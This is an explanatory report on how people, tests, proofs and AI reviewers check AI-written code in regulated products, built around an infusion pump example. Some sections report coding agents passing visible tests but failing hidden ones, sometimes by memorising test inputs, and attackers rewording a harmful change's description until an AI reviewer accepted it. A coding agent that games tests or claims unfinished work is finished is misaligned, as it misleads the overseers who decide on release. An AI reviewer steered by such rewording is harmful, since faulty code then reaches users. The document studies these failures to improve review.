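A smaller change gives the reviewer less to hold in memory. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers did worse on larger and more complex changes. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding faults spread across several parts of a program.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, who frequently broke large tasks into reviewable steps instead of accepting large blocks of AI-written code at once. The interviews don't show whether they caught more faults this way.

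Splitting a change too finely can also hide defects. According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers can often answer questions about maintainability from the nearby lines, but they must understand the whole change to answer questions about functional defects. If an agent puts the infusion pump's new alarm threshold in one pull request and plans another for newborn mode, the reviewer sees a tidy edit, and nobody may notice if the second pull request never arrives. Separating unrelated work is safer than dividing edits that depend on each other.

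Showing files in a better order might help too. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10% considered alphabetical order the best way to go through the files in a change, while 64% worried that it could make them miss bugs.

### Breaks and rotation

*Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) treats decision fatigue as a problem for code reviewers, but no published trial appears to have measured whether scheduled breaks or rotation help reviewers catch more faults. Breaks helped in laboratory monitoring tasks and take little time, so a company needn't wait for such a trial before scheduling them.

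Time limits need more care. In the experiment with a password in a log file, Braz and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice the password if they reviewed for longer, and less likely if they had longer interruptions. Neither was clearly linked to noticing the outdated password protection. These are only correlations, but they support limiting the length of a session and preventing interruptions, rather than limiting the time spent on each change.

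Rotating reviewers between projects might counter habituation, since reviewers approved agents' code more often as they gained experience reviewing it. But it also takes people who know the code off the project, including anyone who remembers that the pump has a newborn mode. A company that assigns two reviewers to each change could rotate only one of them.

### Instructions and checklists

In the logged-password experiment, asking reviewers to look for security problems helped far more than adding a checklist. Braz and colleagues cut a standard 78-item security checklist to 22 items for some participants and to seven for others. All seven items were relevant to the change, and the software warned people who left an item unanswered. Even so, 22 of the 41 people with the seven-item list missed the password.

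Earlier experiments with checklists had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students who used a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant benefit.

Telling reviewers to look for security faults might make them overlook other problems, such as a wrong calculation. This experiment couldn't test that because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. The reverse may have happened to one participant, who received no special instructions, missed the password and reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Instead of giving everyone the same instruction, a company could assign each reviewer a different kind of fault to look for.

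Reviewers could also be told to read the tests before the program. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes an experiment in which people who did this found more faults in the tests and the same share of faults in the program. Reading the tests first could be useful when an agent has written both, because a wrong test can make wrong code look right.

### Explaining the code before approving it

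A review process could also require reviewers to show that they understand a change before they approve it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking them to name the failure they expect before they see the test results, or to work out their own answer before they see the agent's. These steps are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual judgement.

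Most of the evidence on redesigning review comes from tasks other than code review. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, on 199 people who received AI advice about the nutrition of meals. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people disliked the most effective versions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when reviewers are required to fill in a text box, experienced ones may learn to type meaningless text.

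An oral examination is harder to evade. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. At least one of them should thoroughly understand each part of the design and what the code does. If they fail, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

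Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make staff check more carefully, but the research they cite, on pilots who felt accountable, only weakly supports this. A better argument for audits is that they test understanding directly instead of relying on a signature.

Still, a reviewer can understand code without finding its faults. They could explain perfectly how the pump compares pressure with 300 and never mention newborn mode. The examiner would have to ask where else the program uses a pressure threshold.

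There is little evidence from AI-written code on whether redesigning review helps people catch more. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. This habit is sensible, but it gives up much of the time that AI saves.

### Training people with machine failures

Warning people that a machine can fail seems to work less well than letting them see it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also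 missed two of the ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others also missed it. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

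However, the training didn't carry over to wrong diagnoses. At the end, the aid recommended the wrong repair, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but didn't make them watch for missed alarms.

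The analysis included only 23 students, who were tested right after the training, so the size and duration of the benefit are uncertain. If the pattern holds for code, reviewers would need practice with several kinds of failure, such as an agent's pull request with a false description, one with a wrong number, and one that leaves out a file it should have changed.

Reviewers may also need practice without AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation.

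Gan and Gan suggest copying the rules for US reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. For code reviewers, the minimum could be a number of changes checked without AI help, plus a regular test on code with known faults.

### Planted targets at airports

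Airports already test screeners on targets that almost never occur. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners then learn whether they found the fictional threat.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection, which plants images of threats in baggage X-rays, makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport studied found 88% of the planted threats.

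The system has therefore given airports a detection rate for their screeners, which regulated software companies generally don't have for their reviewers. It is harder to show that the system helps screeners find real weapons. Making targets more common should reduce the low-prevalence effect, but real threats are too rare for an airport to measure any improvement easily. This study tested only how realistic the images were.

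When 51 screeners rated 600 of the artificial images, 34% appeared to contain a visual error or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. If screeners learn to spot the artificial images instead of the weapons, their scores will overstate how many real weapons they would find.

### Seeded faults and the estimate of what remains

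A seeded fault is the equivalent in code. Someone plants a known error, and the share that reviewers find indicates how many genuine faults they are missing. If *S* is the number of seeded faults, *s* the number of those that reviewers find, and *n* the number of genuine faults they find, the total number of genuine faults *N* is roughly

N ≈ nS/s

Suppose a company plants 20 faults in the code, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 genuine ones. They found 60% of the planted faults, so they probably found about 60% of the genuine faults too. That would mean the code had about 50 genuine faults (30 ÷ 0.6), of which about 20 remain undetected.

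With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. A reviewer who finds 12 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the number of remaining faults could be from about 8 to 48.

The method also assumes that planted and genuine faults are equally hard to find, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error if they aren't. If reviewers find 60% of the planted faults but only 30 of 100 genuine ones, the method estimates that 20 genuine faults remain when there are actually 70. Genuine faults are likely to be harder to find, because it is easy to plant a changed number or a reversed comparison and much harder to plant a misunderstood requirement. A company could make its planted faults more realistic by copying ones its reviewers missed.

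Gan and Gan recommend counting false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted fault. They calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would typically measure sensitivity, d′, with a standard error of about 0.25. A reviewer whose true d′ is 1.6 could easily score 1.2 or 2.1, so the test can reveal a serious weakness but can't rank reviewers of similar ability.

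Seeding might also make reviewers less reluctant to object. In the earlier example, the company's improved agent produced 50 faulty changes in 10,000, and reviewers missed 30% of them, or 15. Planting 450 more would make nearly 5% of the changes faulty, about the same as before the agent improved. If the miss rate then fell back to 10%, five genuine faults would escape. The company would pay for 450 extra reviews to catch ten more faults, which could easily be worthwhile for the pump. No published trial appears to have tested whether seeding would lower the miss rate for code in this way.

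A planted fault is real code, unlike the fictional gun on a screener's monitor, so it could reach the released product. If the company removes the fault after approval, it releases code that differs from what the reviewer approved. It would be safer to plant whole pull requests that the system can't merge, much as Evans and colleagues added old mammograms under fictitious names. The company should also keep a list of every planted fault and search the final version for them before release.

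### Does a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But reviewers tend to find the same faults difficult. If *m* is the share each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of faults. The second reviewer then lowers the share of missed faults by 12 percentage points, instead of the 24 expected if the misses were independent, and catches only 30% of the faults the first missed.

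Hospitals have long used a second checker for high-risk medicines, with modest results. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. This 29% reduction is close to the 30% in the example, but the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

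Other studies are less encouraging or too small to help. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that replaced double-checking with single-checking for some medicines. Staff reported four errors over seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, but these are far too few errors to detect a difference. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

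One reason is that people often don't do the second check properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists obstacles including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check is unnecessary. It also notes that a completed record doesn't show that the two nurses checked independently. In a simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

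Two-person crews have had similar trouble with automation, as Skitka's experiment with pairs of students showed.

Adding a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If each checks less because they expect the other to catch mistakes, each might miss 60% of them. Even if their misses are independent, 36% of mistakes will then get past both, which is barely better than one careful reviewer who misses 40%.

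Companies can make the two reviews more independent by hiding each reviewer's comments until both have finished. They could also withhold the agent's description from one reviewer, who would work from the requirement instead, or have the reviewers start at opposite ends of the file list. Suppose two reviewers miss faults independently, and each finds them as often as reviewers found the discount fault in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. If both read in the same order, at least one will find a given fault 85% of the time when it is in the first file but only 59% of the time when it is in the last. If they start at opposite ends, the figure is 75% for both files.

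### Reading only the riskiest changes

A company can direct reviewers to the changes most likely to do harm instead of asking them to read everything. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example. Meta's system, RADAR, selects changes that can be merged without a person reading them first. When the paper was written, RADAR had examined more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

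Most AI-generated changes must pass three checks. Fixed rules exclude open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only the safest 20% or 50% qualify, depending on the record of the tool that wrote them. Finally, an AI reviewer must read the code and find no sign of risk. A person reviews any change that fails a check and can still reject the others during a set waiting period.

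Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and Meta reversed them a third as often. RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. The low incident rate suggests that the selection works, at least for a company that can quickly reverse a bad change.

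The approach depends on how well the risk model ranks changes. As an example of its performance, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 50 of 10,000 changes are faulty and people read only the flagged tenth. They would see 30 of the faulty changes. If they caught half of the 50 when they read every change, they would now have to catch 25 of the 30, or 83%, to do as well.

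Reviewers might catch more if they read only the changes that a model flagged. They would have ten times as long for each change, and 3% of what they read would be faulty instead of 0.5%, which should make them less reluctant to object. But no one would review the 20 faulty changes that the model didn't flag. The company would need people to read a random sample of the unflagged changes to estimate how many faults the model was missing.

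The model's estimate must reflect both how likely a fault is and how much harm it could do. The edit to the pump's threshold changes only one number, so a model that relied mainly on size and complexity could rank it among the week's safest changes. Integrity levels exist partly to prevent this mistake. At aviation's level A, a low risk score wouldn't excuse a company from the required code review, but the company could still use the score to decide where reviewers should spend extra time.

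Some AI companies already use a version of this approach for their agents' research work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors do most of the reviewing and pass possible problems to people, but the monitors have gaps in coverage and sometimes fail. The paper recommends measuring how reliably the human reviewers catch problems that the monitors miss. A surge of warnings could also overwhelm those reviewers, so a company that relies on selective reading needs spare reviewers for its worst weeks.

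## Can tests, proofs or other AI systems do the checking?

Machines can do much of the checking, but most checks compare code with something a person or an AI system wrote earlier, such as a specification or a list of expected results. If what they wrote is wrong, faulty code can pass. AI reviewers depend less on a written specification. The best one in a large 2026 benchmark found 72% of the bugs, but AI reviewers do worse when a bug isn't visible in the changed lines.

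### One faulty function

Suppose the infusion pump has three pressure sensors, and its software uses the middle reading so that one broken sensor can't mislead it. A coding agent writes this function:

```
middle(a, b, c):
    if (a < b and b < c) or (c < b and b < a): return b
    if (b < a and a < c) or (c < a and a < b): return a
    return c
```

The function works whenever the three readings differ. But suppose the tube is blocked, the first two sensors both read 400, and the third has failed and reads 0. Neither condition is true, because 400 isn't less than 400, so the function returns 0 and the alarm stays silent.

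Static analysis would probably find no problem in this function. It is good at catching operations that are wrong in almost any program, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before giving it a value, and this function contains none of them.

A tester working from the requirement might try the readings 100, 200 and 300 in all six orders. The function passes all six tests, which together run every line and take every branch. The tests also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, at least in the form that lets linked conditions change together.

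In property-based testing, an engineer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries many random inputs. Here the rule could be that at least two readings are at or below the result and at least two are at or above it. If readings are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, a random set of three has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the fault. A run of 100 sets would expose it about 10% of the time, and a run of 1,000 about 63%. A tool that deliberately repeats values would expose it more often.

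Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes small changes to the program and checks whether any test then fails. If it changes one "less than" to "less than or equal to", all six of the tester's tests still pass, because none of them uses equal readings. An engineer who looks into this may notice the gap. But some changes don't affect what the program does, so the engineer also has to rule those out.

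A formal proof covers every input. A prover would fail to prove that the function obeys the rule about the middle reading, and many provers would return a counterexample such as 400, 400 and 0. If the agent replaces every "less than" with "less than or equal to", the proof succeeds.

### A proof of the wrong specification

Suppose the engineer had instead given the prover the rule that the result must never be below the lowest reading or above the highest. The faulty function satisfies this reasonable-sounding rule because it always returns one of the three readings. The prover would confirm this for all of the roughly one billion possible combinations, but the alarm would still stay silent at readings of 400, 400 and 0.

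A precise specification can also be out of date. If nobody updated the requirement for newborn mode, a prover could confirm that the alarm in that mode sounds at 500 millimetres of mercury, the threshold the manufacturer meant to replace.

AI systems can write specifications too. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, used language models to turn the written requirements for nine Lockheed Martin control systems into statements that a checking tool could test. The method was about as accurate as a NASA toolchain that needs more manual work, and it raised fewer false alarms. However, the models sometimes misinterpreted a requirement, so Wang and colleagues still want people to monitor the results. The models were from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

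### CrowdStrike's validator

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. The company regularly sends customers small files describing suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files caused a widespread outage, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch the company had introduced that February. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 fields, but the code that applied these rules supplied only 20 values. Before release, an automated validator checked each file against the definition, not against the values the code supplied.

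The mismatch did no harm for months. The early files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there too. But the file released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The validator passed it, and customers' computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

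The validator had in effect checked the file against the wrong specification. A person comparing the file with the definition would also have found nothing wrong. Comparing the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code would have exposed the mismatch. CrowdStrike added an automatic check for this eight days after the outage. The company also began testing every new file in the software that would use it, and releasing files in stages so that a bad one reaches fewer computers.

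### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

A coding agent usually writes tests along with the program, and may report that the work is finished once they pass. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that these tests shouldn't count as evidence for a release.

An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may satisfy the tests without meeting the requirement. Sion and April cite a study in which agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because the program had memorised the test inputs. An agent can also misread a requirement and build the same mistake into both the program and its tests, so the tests pass anyway. Even an agent that understands every requirement may test only the situations it considered while writing the code.

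To see how much an independent tester would add, Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services (for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans) five times each. All 15 programs were correct. They then compared sets of tests by running them on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 seeded faults. Some tests came from the builder, and others came from a verifier, a model that started in a fresh context without the builder's reasoning or tests.

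| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and code later | 95.4% |
| Another company's model, specification first and code later | 85.1% |

The best verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. The builder's tests typically missed faults in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, its program recognised a repeated payment even if the user had started a new session, but no test checked this. The builder's tests missed a fault in this behaviour and a similar one in every run, while the verifier caught them in six of ten attempts.

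This result supports having a separate verifier, but it doesn't show how well one would catch an agent's real mistakes, because the builder didn't make any. The services were also small and had unusually precise specifications.

### Programs that fail together

GPT-5.5, the verifier from another company, detected 13 of the faults less often than the verifier that shared the builder's model, and none more often, even though it might seem more independent. Sion and April note that they compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task. It also used little more than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so it may have done less work.

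The study gives some reason to think that different models miss the same faults. In all five runs, the builder and every verifier, from both companies, missed the same one of the 15 faults in the equipment loans service.

In an experiment that Sion and April cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs people wrote independently to do the same job also tended to fail on the same inputs. Like two human reviewers, two such programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were unrelated.

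A company therefore can't assume that two models from different developers will catch each other's mistakes. It would have to measure how often both miss the same fault.

### How well do AI reviewers find bugs?

An AI reviewer reads a change and comments on it, so it can point out problems that no test or specification covers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published in October 2026, tested such reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed, either before or after the project accepted the change.

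The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, the best figure for a model from the same company was 47.7%. The newer reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. This is strong evidence that AI reviewers can catch bugs that people miss. The benchmark scores only whether they find the known bug, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms they raise.

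Performance fell by up to 25.5% on changes from two large private code bases. About 46% of the bugs in the open-source changes were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private ones. The pump's forgotten newborn mode would not be visible in the changed lines.

The AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, averaged over the models. They ran code in only about 8% of their steps. They could also be misled by the text around a change, as people can. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

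An attacker could exploit this weakness. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite research in which attackers practised on their own copy of an AI reviewer, rewording the description of a harmful change until the reviewer accepted it. They succeeded in every case the researchers tested.

Again, mixing models brought no clear benefit. One review by GPT-5.6 found about 57% of the bugs. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to about 61%, and combining reviews by three different models gave about 60%.

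### People and AI reviewers together

According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the human reviewers and the best AI reviewer together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. The human reviewers alone caught about half, but that figure depends on how many bugs of each kind the researchers included. The 82.1% figure also holds only if people would have found the same bugs after seeing the AI's comments.

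*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. When they had the AI's review, they considered most of its points valid and concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more of the minor faults but no more of the serious ones than without it, and they didn't finish sooner or feel more confident.

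A better AI reviewer would direct people to more of the serious faults, so a current model might give a better result. But people may still neglect the code it doesn't mention. A company could try to prevent this by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has finished, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Proofs of AI-written controllers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make proof practical for AI-written code in safety-critical products. In their system, called FORGE, an AI model writes a control program in Java. FORGE then converts the program into mathematical models and checks them with three verification tools. If a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into instructions for the next draft.

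They tested it on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs were about 220 to 620 lines long. All 15 runs produced a program that passed every check within three drafts, while none of 30 programs written in a single attempt passed every check. In another 15 runs, the AI received feedback from the compiler and other basic checks but not from the verification tools, and every final program failed at least one tool.

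The three tools caught different problems. In one draft, the chemical robot's program had a final state with no instructions for what to do next, and only one of the three tools flagged this.

A proof can also succeed because the condition it proves is trivial. An early version of FORGE sometimes generated conditions that were true of any program, and the tools accepted them at once. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates that produced these conditions and added an audit to detect the most obvious cases.

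FORGE's more serious limitation is that it derives the conditions it checks from the generated Java, so a wrong number in the program could presumably reappear in the specification and pass. A separate check traces each requirement to the code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only missing code, not incorrect code. They also have not shown that the mathematical models always mean the same as the Java. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review. This falls short of certification, partly because nobody has qualified the tools.

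### Checking code at AUMOVIO

The pattern checks in AUMOVIO's two-week pilot were much simpler and left out any rule that required following data from one function to another. Zinovyeva and colleagues therefore say that production code still needs an established analysis tool.

The developers narrowly voted the checking tool their most-used, with four votes against three for each of the other two tools. Of the nine developers, one said the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

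Developers also cared about speed. Six of the eight who answered preferred the configuration that included faster models, some of which wrote a function in about 15 to 30 seconds, compared with roughly a minute and a half for the alternative. Developers may also avoid a slow check, even if it is thorough.

Zinovyeva and colleagues say that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. They warn that code can pass the pattern checks and still do the wrong thing or run too slowly.

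### NASA's doubts about AI-written safety arguments

Companies in some regulated industries also write an assurance argument, which explains why a product is safe enough and cites evidence for each claim. Language models could draft these arguments or look for flaws in them.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 14 works on this idea for NASA, eight of which tested how well it worked. Some quizzed models about the notation used in such arguments, although the answers were in online manuals. Others compared the models' output with published examples, which the models might have seen in training. In one study, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that this ability extends to full safety arguments, which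 are much longer and more detailed than the published examples.

They also argued that thinking is the hard part of writing an assurance argument, so a tool that saves typing may save little work. People would still have to supervise the tool, and "we don't know how well humans do it". Models have improved greatly since this review, so its doubts about their ability may be out of date, but how well people supervise them is a separate question.

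Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing these tools with simpler help for people, such as a checklist of common objections. A model that beats an unaided engineer might not beat an engineer with a good checklist.

### Does anyone still need to read the code?

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code, announced a strategy to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin considered reading the code too slow and relied instead on several kinds of tests and quality measures. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the announcement and reports that Martin has since backed away from the approach somewhat.

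There is a good case for reading less code, because reviewers often miss half the faults even in short programs and can't keep up with what agents produce. Seemann, a programmer who was initially sceptical, argues that a process without human code readers only has to be better than the one it replaces. He doesn't claim that such a process exists yet, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

Sion and April propose that people approve a "verification contract" before the agent starts work. It would list what someone must demonstrate about each requirement and which kinds of evidence would count. For the pump, it could require tests of the alarm in every mode and mutation testing that catches every possible mistake in the threshold comparison. After the work, a person would read a report on what the verifier confirmed, found wrong and couldn't check, then decide whether to release the software.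 The contract grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code, so reading it should take less time than reading the code.

The main objection is that a contract contains only what somebody thought to include. If everyone forgets newborn mode, the contract will omit it and the report can still look complete. An engineer might notice the second threshold, but only by reading beyond the changed lines, and an agent told to search the whole program for pressure thresholds could find it too.

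Another objection is that someone must be able to repair the software when it fails. In the sessions Latif and colleagues observed, some people who had accepted AI-written code couldn't find the right file afterwards. An agent could make the repair, but if it can't find the cause, the company will need someone who knows the program.

Legal responsibility is a weaker reason to read the code. Seemann expects courts to blame the person who signed off on the release, since they can't imprison a language model. That gives people who sign off a reason to demand good evidence. But in regulated industries they often haven't read the code themselves, and a careless reading wouldn't protect anyone.

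The dispute therefore depends largely on whether human reading finds serious faults that tests, proofs and AI reviewers miss. No published experiment appears to have measured this for AI-written code in a regulated product. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recommends leaving humans out only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That seems sensible for now, since even the best AI reviewer missed more than a quarter of the known bugs. For the pump's alarm, it may be more useful for an engineer to check the requirements and look for missing modes than to read every line, but the engineer would need to understand the program to do both tasks well.

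### Reviewing specifications and reports

People who stop reading code have to read specifications and reports instead, and they can miss mistakes there too. A mistake in a specification can do more damage than one in the code, because every test and proof based on it may repeat the mistake.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment on AI-written assertions, which are in effect very small specifications. Programmers misjudged about half of the incorrect assertions. A requirement in plain English may be easier to judge than an assertion in code, but it is also easier to write ambiguously.

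An AI verifier can help by pointing out ambiguities. In the study by Sion and April, verifiers that worked from the specification before seeing the code raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. Someone then has to answer those questions, and might accept whatever answer the model suggests.

The documents can also be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. If agents make such documents easier to produce, companies may write more of them than anyone can read carefully.

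Most reports on reliable software would show that everything passed, and people miss rare problems in that situation. False alarms could make this worse. With the most thorough verifier, a rule that every test must pass would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs that Sion and April examined. Most of the failures came from a mistake in the researchers' own testing software, which they discovered after a builder model objected to the results. Even after they fixed it, the rule would have blocked eight of the programs. An engineer who sees several false alarms may start to dismiss the warnings.

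Sion and April call for a study of whether their kind of report helps people make better release decisions. A company could run its own test by changing a threshold in a copy of the specification and counting how many approvers notice.
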